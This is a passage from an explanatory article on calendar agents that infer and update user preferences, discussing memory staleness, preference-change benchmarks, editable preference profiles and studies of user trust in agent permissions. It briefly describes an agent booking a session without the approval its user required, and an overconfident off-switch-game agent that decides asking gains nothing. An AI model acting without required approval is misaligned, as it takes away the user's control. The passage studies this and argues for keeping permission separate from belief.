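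Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks old entries whenever new information arrives. It marks each entry as active or stale, and marks a topic as unknown if the old entry is no longer safe to rely on but nothing has replaced it. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. The system handled only 37.5% of ordinary requests correctly, and a calendar agent would mostly receive ordinary requests. Marking a preference as unknown would still be useful for the user who has recovered, because the agent could hold a tentative gap on the next crowded morning and see whether the user releases it.

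Newer models have trouble with this too. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models six months of simulated conversation and asked which of five replies suited the user now. The best model chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated reply more often than if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. But the models did only 2.7 percentage points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty had another source. The test was also unusually hard because the researchers had removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history.

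A further experiment isolates the problem of change better because the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and a Gemini 4 model only the relevant conversations, including the one about the life event. The models answered 27% and 58% of 200 questions correctly, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. A calendar agent might therefore gain a lot from a short remark such as "I don't need the breaks any more".

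Searching old conversations for similar words is a poor way to find out that a user no longer wants something. A search for "breaks between meetings" will find the request from March but not the remark about the half-marathon. In Li, Paranjape and colleagues' tests, every method of this kind gave worse answers than reading the full history. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), one simulated user's tastes in food changed. A summary that the agent kept revising dropped the old preferences, while a similarity search kept returning them.

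The agent shouldn't discard a preference after every piece of news, either. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often life events change what people want. Participants rated six preferences that they thought a planned event might affect, before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If an agent is 90% sure that its user wants gaps, and the user then starts a new job that has a 17.5% chance of reversing the preference, the agent's confidence should fall to 76%. That is a reason to make the gaps easier to release, but not to remove them.

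### Showing the user the guess

A user can correct all of these errors more easily if they can see what the agent has concluded. An entry in the user profile could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent believes | You like about 15 minutes free after a client call |
| Where it applies | Client calls, but not team meetings |
| Evidence | You moved the next meeting after 9 of 11 client calls since September |
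| Status | Active, last confirmed in November |
| What the agent may do | Hold tentative gaps, but ask before moving a confirmed meeting |

The user might narrow the entry to calls longer than an hour, or mark it as temporary. If the agent shows its evidence, the user can more easily notice a wrong explanation, such as when they moved those meetings only because a colleague was always late. Reading the entry may also influence what the user wants, so the agent shouldn't treat a lack of objections as strong confirmation.

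If the user deletes one of the agent's conclusions but the agent still has the old calendar, it can draw the same conclusion again the following night. The agent could also delete the calendar entries behind the conclusion, but the user may need them for other reasons. It could instead record that the user rejected the conclusion, which prevents the agent from drawing it again but preserves a trace of what the user wanted to remove. The user should be able to choose between these options.

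The last row of the table keeps permission separate from belief. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of action. For the calendar, these would be working out a spaced morning in the background, showing it to the user, and sending the invitations without asking. An agent could be 95% sure that its user wants gaps and still have permission only to suggest them. Keeping the two separate protects the user from an agent like the overconfident one in the off-switch game, which calculated that it would gain nothing by asking. If the user has said that the agent must ask before moving a confirmed meeting, it must ask however confident it is.

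In *DoubleAgents*, users could read and edit the agent's rules, and the agent stopped to ask when no rule covered a situation. For example, if no rule covered a speaker's request to present by video, the organiser decided and the system stored the answer as a new rule. One participant called these pauses one of the most important features, because they showed that the agent wouldn't "just execute something random".

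### What people preferred

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals to judge agents in 14 written scenarios. In one, an agent can book 15-minute review sessions for a language class, and the user has told it to always ask first. On the second day, it proposes a session and waits for approval. On the fourth day, it books a free slot without asking, then tells the user. The session causes no clash, and all the details are correct.

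When two agents did equally good work, participants still chose the one that respected the user's wishes about asking in 88.3% of comparisons. Across the scenarios that followed an agent over a week, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected these wishes began ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting them. In the scenario where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust ended at 3.43, one point below where it began.

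People were more forgiving of an agent that asked too often than of one that acted without required approval. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices went to an agent that asked first but left something out, such as the meaning of one phrase, rather than to one that did complete work without asking. When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, 85% went to an agent that asked unnecessarily but got everything right, rather than to one that didn't ask but did incomplete work. This supports holding or proposing gaps when the agent is unsure of its permission, though it also shows that people won't accept poor work just because the agent followed their instructions.

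Timing also mattered. Participants would have accepted correct help that competed with their current task only 26.7% of the time, but would have accepted help that arrived the next morning 97.8% of the time, even if it needed correcting. They were reading about these situations and didn't have to make the corrections, so real users may be less patient. Still, a calendar agent rarely needs an answer within minutes. It could prepare the packed and spaced versions of Thursday's meetings on Tuesday night and show the user both on Wednesday morning, before sending any invitations.
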